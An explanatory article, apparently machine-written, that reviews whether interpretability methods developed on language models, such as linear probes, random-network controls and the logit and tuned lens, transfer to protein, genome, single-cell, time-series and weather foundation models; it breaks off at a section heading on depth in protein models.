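# Do interpretability findings from language models carry over to scientific foundation models?

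## Scientific foundation models and the assumptions borrowed from language models

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2024 they have also tried these methods on scientific foundation models. Developers pretrain these large networks on scientific data, such as protein sequences, DNA, gene expression, weather records or time series, and other people reuse them for many tasks.

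Some scientific foundation models are essentially language models trained on amino acids instead of words. Others forecast temperature across the globe and have no vocabulary. Interpretability methods rely on assumptions about how a network stores and uses information, and most of the evidence for those assumptions comes from models trained on text. Studying protein, genome and weather models could show which assumptions hold for neural networks in general and which are specific to language models.

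### The models

Proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acids, so a protein can go into a network as a string of letters. ESM-2, from Meta, is a standard baseline among protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformer encoder in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, alternates attention modules, which move information between positions in the sequence, with small networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform each position separately. ESM-2 is trained to predict hidden amino acids from the ones on both sides. ESM3 takes in protein structure and function alongside sequence. ESM C, a sequence-only relative, comes in three sizes, the largest with 6 billion parameters and 80 layers according to its release page, Biohub's *ESMC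 6B hf*. The ProGen models work from left to right and predict each amino acid from those before it, as a chatbot does with words.

Evo 2 does the same with DNA, one nucleotide at a time. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs and can take in a million at once. It is only partly a transformer, because its architecture, StripedHyena 2, combines attention with three kinds of convolution, an operation that mixes neighbouring positions through a filter (*Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life*, 2025).

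Single-cell models, by contrast, start from sequencing experiments that estimate how active each gene is in one cell. The result is a list of thousands of numbers in no particular order. The review *Single-cell foundation models* treats this lack of order as a fundamental difficulty because transformers generally expect a sequence. Developers therefore have to impose one. Geneformer does this by dividing each gene's expression by that gene's typical level across the whole training corpus, then ranking the genes by the result (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*). Housekeeping genes, which are active in every cell, move down the list, while genes that are unusually active for their own range move up. The network then predicts hidden genes from a vocabulary of 20,271.

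scGPT keeps the amounts. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, describe how it sorts a cell's expression values into 50 bins and adds a vector for the gene to a vector for its bin. It predicts the bin of each hidden gene twice, once from the other genes and once more with the help of a summary vector for the whole cell.

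The weather models are the furthest from language. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest et al., 2026) compares three of them: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Aurora from Microsoft, and ArchesWeather, which took roughly a hundredth of the computing power to train. Each takes two successive states of the atmosphere and produces the next, as continuous fields of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure. An encoder turns the physical variables into internal vectors, a stack of processor blocks updates them, and a decoder turns them back into physical variables. GraphCast passes messages between 40,962 points on a mesh that covers the globe. Aurora and ArchesWeather arrange transformer blocks in a U-Net, a layout that shrinks the grid partway through and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry an early state past the middle blocks directly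 to the late ones.

Time-series models forecast or fill in any sequence of measurements, such as electricity demand or heartbeats. Chronos, from Amazon, rescales the measurements and rounds each to one of about four thousand values, so that an ordinary language-model architecture can process the numbers like words. MOMENT, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, cuts the series into short patches and keeps the values continuous.

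| Model | A token or position is | Vocabulary or output | Training objective | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical language model | a word or piece of a word | tens of thousands of tokens or more | predict the next token | transformer |
| ESM-2, ESM C | an amino acid | about 20 amino acids | predict hidden tokens | transformer encoder |
| ESM3 | an amino acid, with structure and function | separate output heads for sequence and structure | predict hidden tokens | transformer |
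| ProGen2, ProGen3 | an amino acid | about 20 amino acids | predict the next token | transformer decoder; in ProGen3 only part of the network runs for each token |
| Evo 2 | a nucleotide | 4 nucleotides | predict the next token | convolutions mixed with attention |
| Geneformer | a gene, placed by rank | 20,271 genes | predict hidden genes | transformer encoder |
| scGPT | a gene plus its expression bin | 50 expression bins | predict hidden expression values | transformer |
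| GraphCast | a point on a global mesh | continuous weather fields | predict the change over 6 hours | encoder, graph network of 16 blocks, decoder |
| Aurora | a cell of a three-dimensional grid | continuous weather fields | predict the full state 6 hours ahead | encoder, U-Net of 48 transformer blocks with skip connections, decoder |
| ArchesWeather | a cell of a three-dimensional grid | continuous weather fields | predict the change over 24 hours | encoder, U-Net of 32 transformer blocks with skip connections, decoder |
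| Chronos | one rounded measurement | about 4,000 values | predict the next token | encoder-decoder transformer |
| MOMENT | a patch of consecutive measurements | continuous values | reconstruct hidden patches | transformer encoder |

A model's vocabulary affects how easily researchers can label its internal representations. When they run a language model's internal vector through the output head, they get words, which already name concepts. The same operation on ESM-2 gives probabilities for twenty amino acids, none of which means "zinc-binding site". Researchers therefore need another source of labels for anything a protein model represents above the level of a single amino acid.

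Fill-in-the-blank training also causes problems, because some language-model experiments assume that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. One such experiment disturbs a layer at early tokens and measures the effect on later tokens. In ESM-2, every position can draw on every other, so to repeat the experiment, Siji and colleagues instead measured the effect on masked positions they had left undisturbed.

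### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer and each position, a network holds a vector of numbers called an activation. In most of these models a layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Write hₖ for the state after block k and Fₖ for what the block computes (in a transformer, attention followed by an MLP). Then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁),

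and substituting repeatedly gives

hₖ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + … + Fₖ(hₖ₋₁).

So the state at any depth, called the residual stream, is the encoded input plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this sum as central to interpretability because it lets researchers attribute parts of the result to particular components. Beylich and colleagues write the same equation for all three weather models, which is a good reason to expect some of the methods to carry over.

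The fit is imperfect, though. In a U-Net, the sum is interrupted between input and output because the vectors change size between stages and the skip connections bring in activations from much earlier in the network. Aurora's final state has 1,024 numbers at each grid cell, while the early states at the same resolution have 512. GraphCast keeps a second residual stream on the edges of its mesh.

Many individual entries in such a vector, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a poor place to look for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept instead corresponds to a direction φ in activation space, that the length of the activation's projection onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding a multiple of φ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king"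 minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector separates the male word from the female word in both pairs.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the popularity of the term "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 447 papers that used it in 2025 alone. Much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. The strong form holds that networks represent all their features as directions, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of those directions, α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …. This is false, because language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are directions, and it is hard to see what could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only after someone specifies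 the model, layer, concept and dataset.

An experiment on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of concept. Researchers trained a network on game records and then tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it labeled pieces as black or white, but 99 percent of the time when it labeled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A biologist's probe may likewise fail because the model represents the same information using a different concept from the one the biologist chose.

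There are also theoretical arguments for why linear directions should arise, but Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known ones cover only the last layer before the output. Those arguments assume a model that assigns probabilities to tokens. GraphCast and MOMENT do not do that, so for them the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

Superposition is a related idea that explains why a single neuron can have several meanings. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more than d concepts by giving each its own direction, and the slight interference between them is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings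 can arise even when a network has enough dimensions for all its concepts, and the methods used to separate superposed concepts can return clean-looking features even when there was no superposition.

The methods themselves are quick to state:

- A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations.
- The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer with the model's own output head.
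- The tuned lens first passes the intermediate state through a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) for that layer, which translates it into the form the output head expects.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active items, called features, from a large learned dictionary.
- Ablation removes a component or feature and measures how the output changes.
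- Steering adds to or rescales activations in order to change the output in a chosen way.
- Circuit analysis searches for a small subset of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task, and scores it by faithfulness, the share of performance that remains after replacing everything outside the subset.

Any of these can produce an apparent finding by chance. Careful studies therefore include a random control, which repeats the analysis on untrained weights, random directions or matched unrelated features.

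### Seven assumptions

Behind the methods stand seven assumptions, which researchers rarely set out together.

1. Concepts are linearly readable. Probing depends on this most directly, and a probe's success on one concept gives no guarantee for the next.

2. All layers share one coordinate system that the output head can read. The logit lens needs this to be true. Nothing in the training enforces it, since a layer can rotate its vectors as long as a later layer rotates them back. The residual stream also accumulates an offset as the blocks add to it.

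3. Sparse dictionaries recover human concepts. An SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active items. It contains no term for meaning, so any match between dictionary items and the categories of biology or meteorology is an empirical discovery.

4. A readable feature is one that the model uses. Activations can contain information that plays no part in the output, and a probe will find it all the same. Barez and colleagues build use into their definition of a feature, which has to be causally relevant as well as predictive.

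5. Adding a direction changes behaviour predictably. The best-known case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet: turning it up made the model write about the bridge. A reader can see at a glance that this worked. Whether an altered protein sequence now folds or functions differently is a question for the laboratory, or for another model.

6. Small circuits explain behaviour. Circuit research on language models began with narrow tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Predicting a masked gene or tomorrow's wind over the Atlantic may not break down into tasks of that size.

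7. Different models learn the same things. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, on which models converge on similar algorithms, from a strong version, on which their internal representations converge too. They find more support for the weak one. If even that failed between language and biology, researchers would have to establish every finding afresh for each kind of model.

A concept might be perfectly readable in a model yet useless for steering it, and a faithful circuit might consist of parts that nobody can name.

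### Why scientific models are a useful test

Language models have no independent reference data for checking interpretations. If an SAE feature is active on passages about lying, the label "deception" depends on how a person or another model reads those passages. For proteins, cells and the atmosphere, scientists have spent decades assembling reference data for purposes unrelated to neural networks, and interpretations of scientific models can be checked against it.

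In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared the features they found in ESM-2 with up to 143 known biological concepts, including binding sites and structural motifs. ProteinGym, a benchmark that Siji and colleagues use, collects 217 experiments that each measured the effects of many mutations to a protein. For gene regulation, perturbation experiments silence or activate one gene and record which others respond. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* compares the attention patterns of Geneformer and scGPT with data of this kind. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) uses measured maps of how DNA folds inside the nucleus to test whether Evo 2 responds differently to real folding boundaries than to matched random controls, and finds that it does not. Weather models can be checked against physical laws as well as measurements.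 Away from the equator, large-scale winds stay close to geostrophic balance, in which the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation cancel, so researchers can check whether a forecast decoded from the middle of a weather model respects that balance.

Biological databases are incomplete because they list only what biologists have already found. A feature that matches no entry could be noise or something new, and biologists cannot tell which from the database alone. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that people have no word for.

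A second difficulty is that some of the models may not be very good. Kedzierska and colleagues tested the original Geneformer and scGPT without any task-specific training and found that both separated cell types less well than simply keeping the 2,000 most variable genes. Chen and colleagues have since trained larger versions of Geneformer. The largest, with 316 million parameters, beat conventional classifiers on four gene-level tasks without task-specific training. But much of the interpretability work on single-cell models concerns the earlier ones. When researchers find no gene regulation inside one of those earlier models, it may be because their method failed or because the model never learned any.

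## What linear probes can read from scientific models

The most direct way to find out whether a model has learned something is to train a probe for it. Researchers freeze the model, run labelled examples through it, save the activations at one layer, and fit a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from them. They then test the probe on examples not used to fit it. For example, the labels might mark which amino acids are in a helix. If the probe predicts these labels accurately for new proteins, the activations contain information about helices that a weighted sum can extract.

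A label can apply to a single position or to a whole sequence. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), an early study of protein models, fed each amino acid's activation straight to the classifier to predict binding sites and secondary structure, the local folding of the chain into helices and strands. A protein's location in the cell is a label for the whole chain, so researchers usually average the activations over all positions before classifying it. This averaging, known as mean pooling, affects how a good score should be interpreted.

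So does the choice of score. In the binding-site data of *BERTology Meets Biology*, only 4.8 percent of amino acids were binding sites, and a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 95 percent of the time. The study therefore took the positions that the probe ranked highest, up to a twentieth of the protein's length, and counted how many really were binding sites. It did the same for contacts, pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein, using the top L/5 pairs for a protein of length L. Work on genomes mostly uses the Matthews correlation coefficient,

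MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN count the false ones. It is 1 for a perfect probe and about 0 for guessing, however rare the label. For continuous quantities, researchers report the mean squared error or R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe accounts for.

### Present or used

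A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, information that a probe could read from the encoded input may still be readable twenty layers later, even if none of those layers used it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the output changes.

Which layer matters most can depend on how importance is measured. Cho, Kim and Kim, in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, measured how far each of 8,008 single-letter DNA variants moved the activation at its own position in each layer of Evo 2 and of Nucleotide Transformer v2, a fill-in-the-blank DNA model. The variants came from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their medical significance. In both models, the shift at a layer in the middle of the network classified the variants best.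 They then trained one classifier on all the layers together and removed the layers one at a time. Removing a fairly early layer hurt the classifier most in Nucleotide Transformer, while in Evo 2 it was a deep layer. This experiment measures how much the added classifier depends on each layer, so it gives no direct evidence about how Evo 2 makes its own predictions. But since the best-scoring layer was not the one the combined classifier relied on most, it is unlikely to be a good guide to which layers the model itself relies on.

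A score also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Lee and colleagues note that one set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies (such as "man is to king as woman is to queen") in one test, but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one.

### What an untrained network already gives

Probes also work on untrained networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes on randomly initialised language models do surprisingly well for both words and sentences, and concludes that accuracy alone does not reflect what a representation encodes. It proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This count includes both the probe's final accuracy and the effort of learning it, and it separates trained from untrained networks by a wide margin.

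For biological sequences, part of the explanation is arithmetic. An untrained network gives each amino acid a random vector eₐ. Average these vectors over a protein of length L in which amino acid a occurs nₐ times, and the result is

Σₐ (nₐ/L) eₐ.

If each of the twenty amino acids has a random embedding vector in a space of several hundred dimensions, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can then recover each amino acid's fraction of the sequence, nₐ/L, exactly from the average embedding. A linear probe can therefore read any property that is a weighted sum of these fractions before any layer has run. *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function* (2021) states the practical consequence in its title.

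Attention gives a probe another way to succeed. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) reports that similar inputs land fairly close together in the last layer of even a randomised transformer, presumably because attention picks out similar stretches of sequence whatever the starting vectors. Proteins with similar sequences tend to share ancestry and function, so a probe can do well by recognising related proteins.

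The study probes trained protein models and, as a baseline, a copy of the 35-million-parameter ESM-2 with randomised weights. It treats the copy's score as what a probe can achieve from sequence similarity alone. It also replaces the activations with random vectors to measure how well a probe does with no information about the protein. It then puts the scores on a common scale, (p − r)/(q − r), where p is the model's score, r is the score for random vectors and q is the best model's score.

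Other controls hold different things fixed. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights within each matrix of ESM-2, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. *Information-Theoretic Probing* kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an early language model, and randomised every layer above them, so any remaining gap between this control and the fully trained model had to come from the processing of context.

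*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) generalizes the problem, starting from a known theorem about random features. An untrained network with d outputs computes d arbitrary functions of its input, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum approximates almost any smooth quantity to any desired accuracy. A probe can therefore succeed on a wide enough network even if the network has learned nothing.

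A successful probe is therefore compatible with two very different situations. The property may be one of the main axes along which the activations vary. Or the activations may lie on a complicated curved surface from which a weighted sum can extract countless quantities, this one included, while most of the variation has nothing to do with it. Kutluozen and colleagues tell these apart by running the regression backwards and predicting the activations from the properties:

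R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, z(x) is the list of properties, and W and μ are the fitted weights and offset. A high value means the properties account for most of the variance in the activations. A list of r independent properties can never account for more variance than the r largest principal components, so the paper also reports the result as a fraction of that maximum. As a further check, the probe is trained under one condition and tested under another.

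In a simulation with two known properties, an untrained network about 100 units wide was already as readable as a trained one, with a forward R² near 1, but its reverse R² levelled off around 0.2. At a width of 1,024, a trained network had a reverse R² of 0.99 if its training penalised large weights and 0.78 if it did not. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases.

The experiments on real networks all used vision models. On drawn scenes with known object positions, probes on the image model DINOv3 reached an R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. A better-tuned penalty on the probe raised the random network's score to 0.66, so part of that gap came from how the probe was fitted. The reverse test separated the two networks more sharply, at 0.18 against 0.02, but in one of the two drawing styles the pretrained model reached only 35 percent of its ceiling. When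 probes trained on one style were tested on the other, correlations fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

The reverse test also has limitations. On two standard image benchmarks, probes read the pretrained network better than its random counterpart, yet the pretrained network scored lower on the reverse test. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that the test undercounts properties that a model stores in sparse or low-variance directions, or around a curve. If superposition holds in protein models, each of thousands of concepts gets only a small share of the variance, so a low reverse score would not be surprising. A weather model looks like a better candidate for the test, since meteorologists already have the physical fields to use as z.

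### Proteins

The strongest evidence from protein models concerns contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch. *BERTology Meets Biology* trained a probe to predict contacts from the attention weights of all the heads in a layer. (An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention module, each with its own pattern of links between positions.) *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) drops the trained probe. It identifies a small cluster of heads and averages their attention maps, using no learned weights at prediction time. This predicts contacts better than the Categorical Jacobian, a method that needs about 19L altered copies of a protein with L amino acids. Because no probe is trained once the heads are chosen, the random-features explanation is unlikely to account for this result.

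The averaging failed on the two left-to-right protein models in the study, so fill-in-the-blank training may be important, although both models come from one family. Also, a contact belongs to a pair of positions, and an attention weight depends on a product of two activations, so the result shows that contacts are easy to read but not that they correspond to a direction in activation space.

Secondary structure is a property of single positions, and how much pretraining helps predict it depends on the architecture. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) compares several pretrained protein models with versions that start from random weights, on four standard test sets. With pretraining, ESM-2 performed best. Without it, ESM-2 and ProtModernBERT kept a non-trivial part of their accuracy, and the gap between them largely disappeared, while ProtBert, an older model, fell almost to chance. ProtBert without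 pretraining also did much worse at predicting where in the cell a protein ends up.

These differences suggest that every architecture needs its own untrained control. The diffusion study compared about ten models against a single randomised ESM-2, and a randomised ProtBert might well have given a much lower baseline. A matched control matters most for whole-protein properties such as function, where amino-acid composition and family resemblance can account for much of a probe's accuracy.

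### Genomes

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) ran the broadest set of probes on DNA models, fitting logistic regressions to the frozen activations of 40 models on 100 classification tasks. The mean Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.488 with all the training data, 0.253 with ten labelled examples per class, and 0.106 with one.

Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Probes did best at recognising promoters (the stretches where the copying of a gene begins), coding sequence and species. They did badly on DNA methylation, long non-coding RNAs and viruses, and with one example per class they scored within 0.03 of guessing on all three. Ledneva and colleagues link the easier tasks to signals spread through the whole sequence, such as the proportion of the letters G and C. A random network with mean pooling also passes on such signals, so the tasks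 with the best scores are the ones that most need an untrained control.

*GENEB* compares pretrained models with one another, and one of its comparisons partly serves as a control. Models pretrained on a broad range of species outperformed a model of the same general design pretrained on microbes. The largest difference, 0.222, was on splice sites, the places where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a gene's transcript. Bacterial genomes have almost no such sites. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, but the gap appears where biology predicts it, and architecture would have difficulty explaining that pattern.

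*Tokenization to Transfer*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares seven pretrained genomic models with randomly initialized copies on 52 tasks. The random copies performed surprisingly well. Pretraining seemed to help models that read DNA in longer chunks, while models that read one letter at a time often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read chunks. The first version of the paper, *Genomic Foundationless Models*, reported that random networks could match or beat pretrained ones both with frozen features and after fine-tuning.

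Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on the new task, so a comparison after fine-tuning measures how good a starting point pretraining provides. This is only indirect evidence about what the frozen activations contain, but it gives the clearest breakdown by task. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, fine-tuned the transformer DNABERT-2 and two smaller convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova, with and without pretraining. The table gives the models' MCC scores multiplied by 100.

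| Task | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, not pretrained | Gap | U-Net, not pretrained | ConvNova, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcription-factor binding | 70.1 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 43.9 | 47.2 |
| Splice sites | 85.0 | 55.5 | 29.5 | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Promoters | 77.4 | 54.3 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 74.1 |
| Mouse transcription-factor binding | 68.4 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| Histone marks in yeast | 56.0 | 42.3 | 13.7 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
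| SARS-CoV-2 variants | 71.0 | 67.9 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 67.9 |

The gap between pretrained DNABERT-2 and the same model trained from scratch is widest on transcription-factor binding (predicting where regulatory proteins attach to DNA) and almost disappears for virus variants. The two convolutional networks gained less than half a point on average from pretraining. Without pretraining, both roughly matched the pretrained DNABERT-2 on splice sites, so the 29-point gap there mostly reflects how badly DNABERT-2 learns the task from scratch. The pretrained transformer outperforms all the other models by a wide margin only on human transcription-factor binding.

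Karpinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, but the models also differ in vocabulary. DNABERT-2 has a vocabulary of 4,096 chunks, built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbours, while the convolutional networks in the table read single letters. The results in *Tokenization to Transfer* suggest that the vocabulary explains the difference, but this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Mean pooling gives some reason to consider the vocabulary. Four random vectors are linearly independent in any network of realistic width, but 4,096 vectors cannot be in several hundred dimensions, so averaging them in an untrained network loses more information about the input.

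Studies disagree about whether pretraining helps models predict histone marks, which are chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. Karpinsky and colleagues found a moderate gap between pretrained and random models. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025), summarising earlier work, lists histone marks and enhancers among the tasks on which random models match or outperform pretrained ones. *DNAZEN* (2025) found that starting its model from DNABERT-2's weights made little difference on most histone tasks but a clear difference on splice sites and mouse transcription-factor binding, though the model also had its own pretraining.

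*Tokenization to Transfer* also reports that the models' embeddings barely change in response to clinically relevant mutations. The readout may explain some of this, since averaging over a thousand positions dilutes a change at one of them. In Nucleotide Transformer v2, Cho and colleagues got better results from a single number, the size of the shift at a middle layer, than from the usual 1,024-number average at the last layer. AUROC improved by 0.049, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1.

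Weak probe results may also reflect limits of the models themselves. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that missing DNA is so hard to predict from the surrounding sequence that models never make confident predictions, disagree with one another, and make little use of relations between tokens. If this is right, better probes can recover only a limited amount of additional information from these models.

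### Time series

Synthetic data makes time-series models convenient to probe, because whoever generates a series knows the true value of every parameter behind it. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated series for seven concepts:

- a trend, with a given slope
- a level shift, where the average jumps
- a variance shift, where the size of the fluctuations changes
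- a random walk
- an AR(1) process, xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, in which each value is a multiple φ of the one before plus noise
- a spectral series, the sum of several sine waves
- a time-warped sine wave, stretched in some places and squeezed in others

Researchers averaged the activations of Chronos and MOMENT at each layer, trained linear probes on 80 percent of the series to predict the parameters, and measured the squared error on the rest.

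Linear probes could typically recover most of the concepts by the second transformer layer, and accuracy improved little after that. Errors were low for trend slopes, level shifts and the AR(1) coefficient. For variance shifts, errors kept falling in deeper layers. The frequencies of sine waves and the degree of warping were the hardest to recover at any depth. Probes on Chronos had lower errors than probes on MOMENT for every concept. When the researchers shortened the series, errors in the deeper layers depended more on how much history remained.

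Some of the easy concepts are more impressive than others. A linear probe could find a least-squares slope in the raw series, because the slope is a weighted sum of the input values. Recovering a frequency or an AR(1) coefficient takes nonlinear computation. Pandey and colleagues probed the released models without an untrained Chronos for comparison, so their probe errors do not show how much of the early readability came from training.

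A probe trained on one concept alone performed worse when applied to a mixture of concepts. This seems to conflict with a second result: the activation for a mixture was close to the sum of the activations for its parts, with cosine similarity near 1 in most layers of Chronos. The main exception to this additive pattern was a spectral series combined with a level shift.

Both can be true. Write e₁ for the activation of a pure trend and e₂ for that of a level shift, and suppose that the mixture's activation is exactly e₁ + e₂. A trend probe with weights w and offset b then returns

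w·(e₁ + e₂) + b = (w·e₁ + b) + w·e₂.

The part in brackets is the right answer, and w·e₂ is an error. A probe trained only on pure trends won't necessarily have weights that make this error vanish, so it can do poorly on mixtures even when the vectors add almost perfectly. The cosine similarities may also overstate how well the vectors add, because vectors that share a large common component point in nearly the same direction whatever else they contain. Real measurements are nearly always mixtures, so the probes' failure to transfer matters more in practice than how well the vectors add.

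### Single cells and the atmosphere

*Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models* uses linear probes on the single-cell models Geneformer and UCE to locate the layers where biological concepts appear. It is harder to show that the network contributed something, since the probe has to beat one trained on the raw expression values. Kedzierska and colleagues found that a plain list of variable genes separated cell types better than the early models did, which suggests that this baseline is hard to beat.

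*Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) introduces software for exploring the activations of GraphCast and applies it to two cases. The software uses principal component analysis rather than trained probes. The user draws a circle on the map, and the tool finds the directions along which the activations inside it vary most, then maps those directions over the whole globe.

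The first component for a circle around a low-pressure trough over North America showed alternating positive and negative patches that lined up with the waves in the northern mid-latitudes. A day later, the pattern had moved with the trough. On a June date with less distinct waves, the pattern was weaker and tilted the other way. The first component for a circle over the Sahel followed specific humidity across much of the tropics but matched it less well beyond about 50 degrees of latitude. Several of the same activation channels contributed on both dates.

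A link between humidity and a leading component is in one respect stronger evidence than a good probe score, because it suggests that humidity accounts for much of the variation, which is what the reverse test measures. But Tempest and colleagues judged the match by looking at maps for a handful of dates, and they call the cases preliminary. Humidity is also one of GraphCast's inputs, so a direction that tracks it may only copy the input. It would be more informative to probe for something GraphCast has to compute, and to run the same probe on an untrained GraphCast for comparison.

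### How far the first assumption holds

The evidence that concepts are linearly readable is strongest for protein structure, where pretraining clearly improves on a random network. It is much weaker for protein function, and will remain so until each model is compared with an untrained copy of itself. In genomic models, the result depends on the task. Training data has a real effect for splice sites, and pretraining gives a large benefit for transcription-factor binding after fine-tuning, but probes recover little about methylation or long non-coding RNAs. In time-series models, simple patterns are linearly readable when they occur alone, but frequencies, warping and mixtures are much less so. For single-cell and weather models, linear readability is still a working assumption, because the published work locates or illustrates concepts without comparing the models with untrained networks.

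## Decoding intermediate layers: the logit lens in protein and weather models

The logit lens feeds the state after a middle layer into the model's output head, skipping the layers between. It therefore needs no labels, unlike a probe, which can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. The result has the same form as the model's real output, such as a probability for each amino acid or a map of tomorrow's winds. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of provisional predictions, which can show how the final one develops.

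The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The method works only if all layers share one coordinate system, so that the output head can decode the middle layers. This is the second of the seven assumptions.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model's output head normalises the last state and multiplies it by a matrix W with one column for each token. In a model with n blocks, the real output is therefore

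Norm(hₖ + Fₖ₊₁(hₖ) + … + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁)) W,

where hₖ is the state after block k and the F terms are what the later blocks add. The logit lens drops the F terms:

LogitLensₖ = Norm(hₖ) W.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe two ways the logit lens can go wrong. The first is bias. If the later blocks add roughly the same vector for every input, the output head comes to depend on that vector, which the lens leaves out. They measured the bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the probability distributions p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. At most layers of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ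 by 0.0068 bits.

The other problem is representational drift, in which distant layers represent the same feature along different directions. A model with two-dimensional states and two possible answers, yes and no, shows the effect of both problems. Its output head uses the first coordinate as the score for yes and the second as the score for no, with no normalisation. The final state is (2, 0) when the answer is yes and (0, 2) when it is no. Suppose a middle layer already holds the answer, but its states are the final states rotated 90° anticlockwise and then shifted by (0, 1). The middle layer's state is then (0, 3) for yes and (−2, 1) for no.

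The logit lens gives yes a score of 0 and no a score of 3 in the first case, and −2 and 1 in the second. No wins by three points both times. Anyone looking at these results would conclude that the model leans towards no at this layer and only later works out the answer, when in fact the layer separates the two cases perfectly. An affine map corrects the error. With

A = [0 1; −1 0] and b = (−1, 0),

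the state (0, 3) becomes (3, 0) + (−1, 0) = (2, 0), and the state (−2, 1) becomes (1, 2) + (−1, 0) = (0, 2). Both are now in the form that the output head expects.

The tuned lens learns such a map, called a translator, for every layer:

TunedLensₖ = Norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ) W.

Belrose and colleagues train each translator to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. They chose this target because training on the actual next word could teach the translator things that the model has not learned. On the language models they tested, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had far less bias.

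### Depth in protein models

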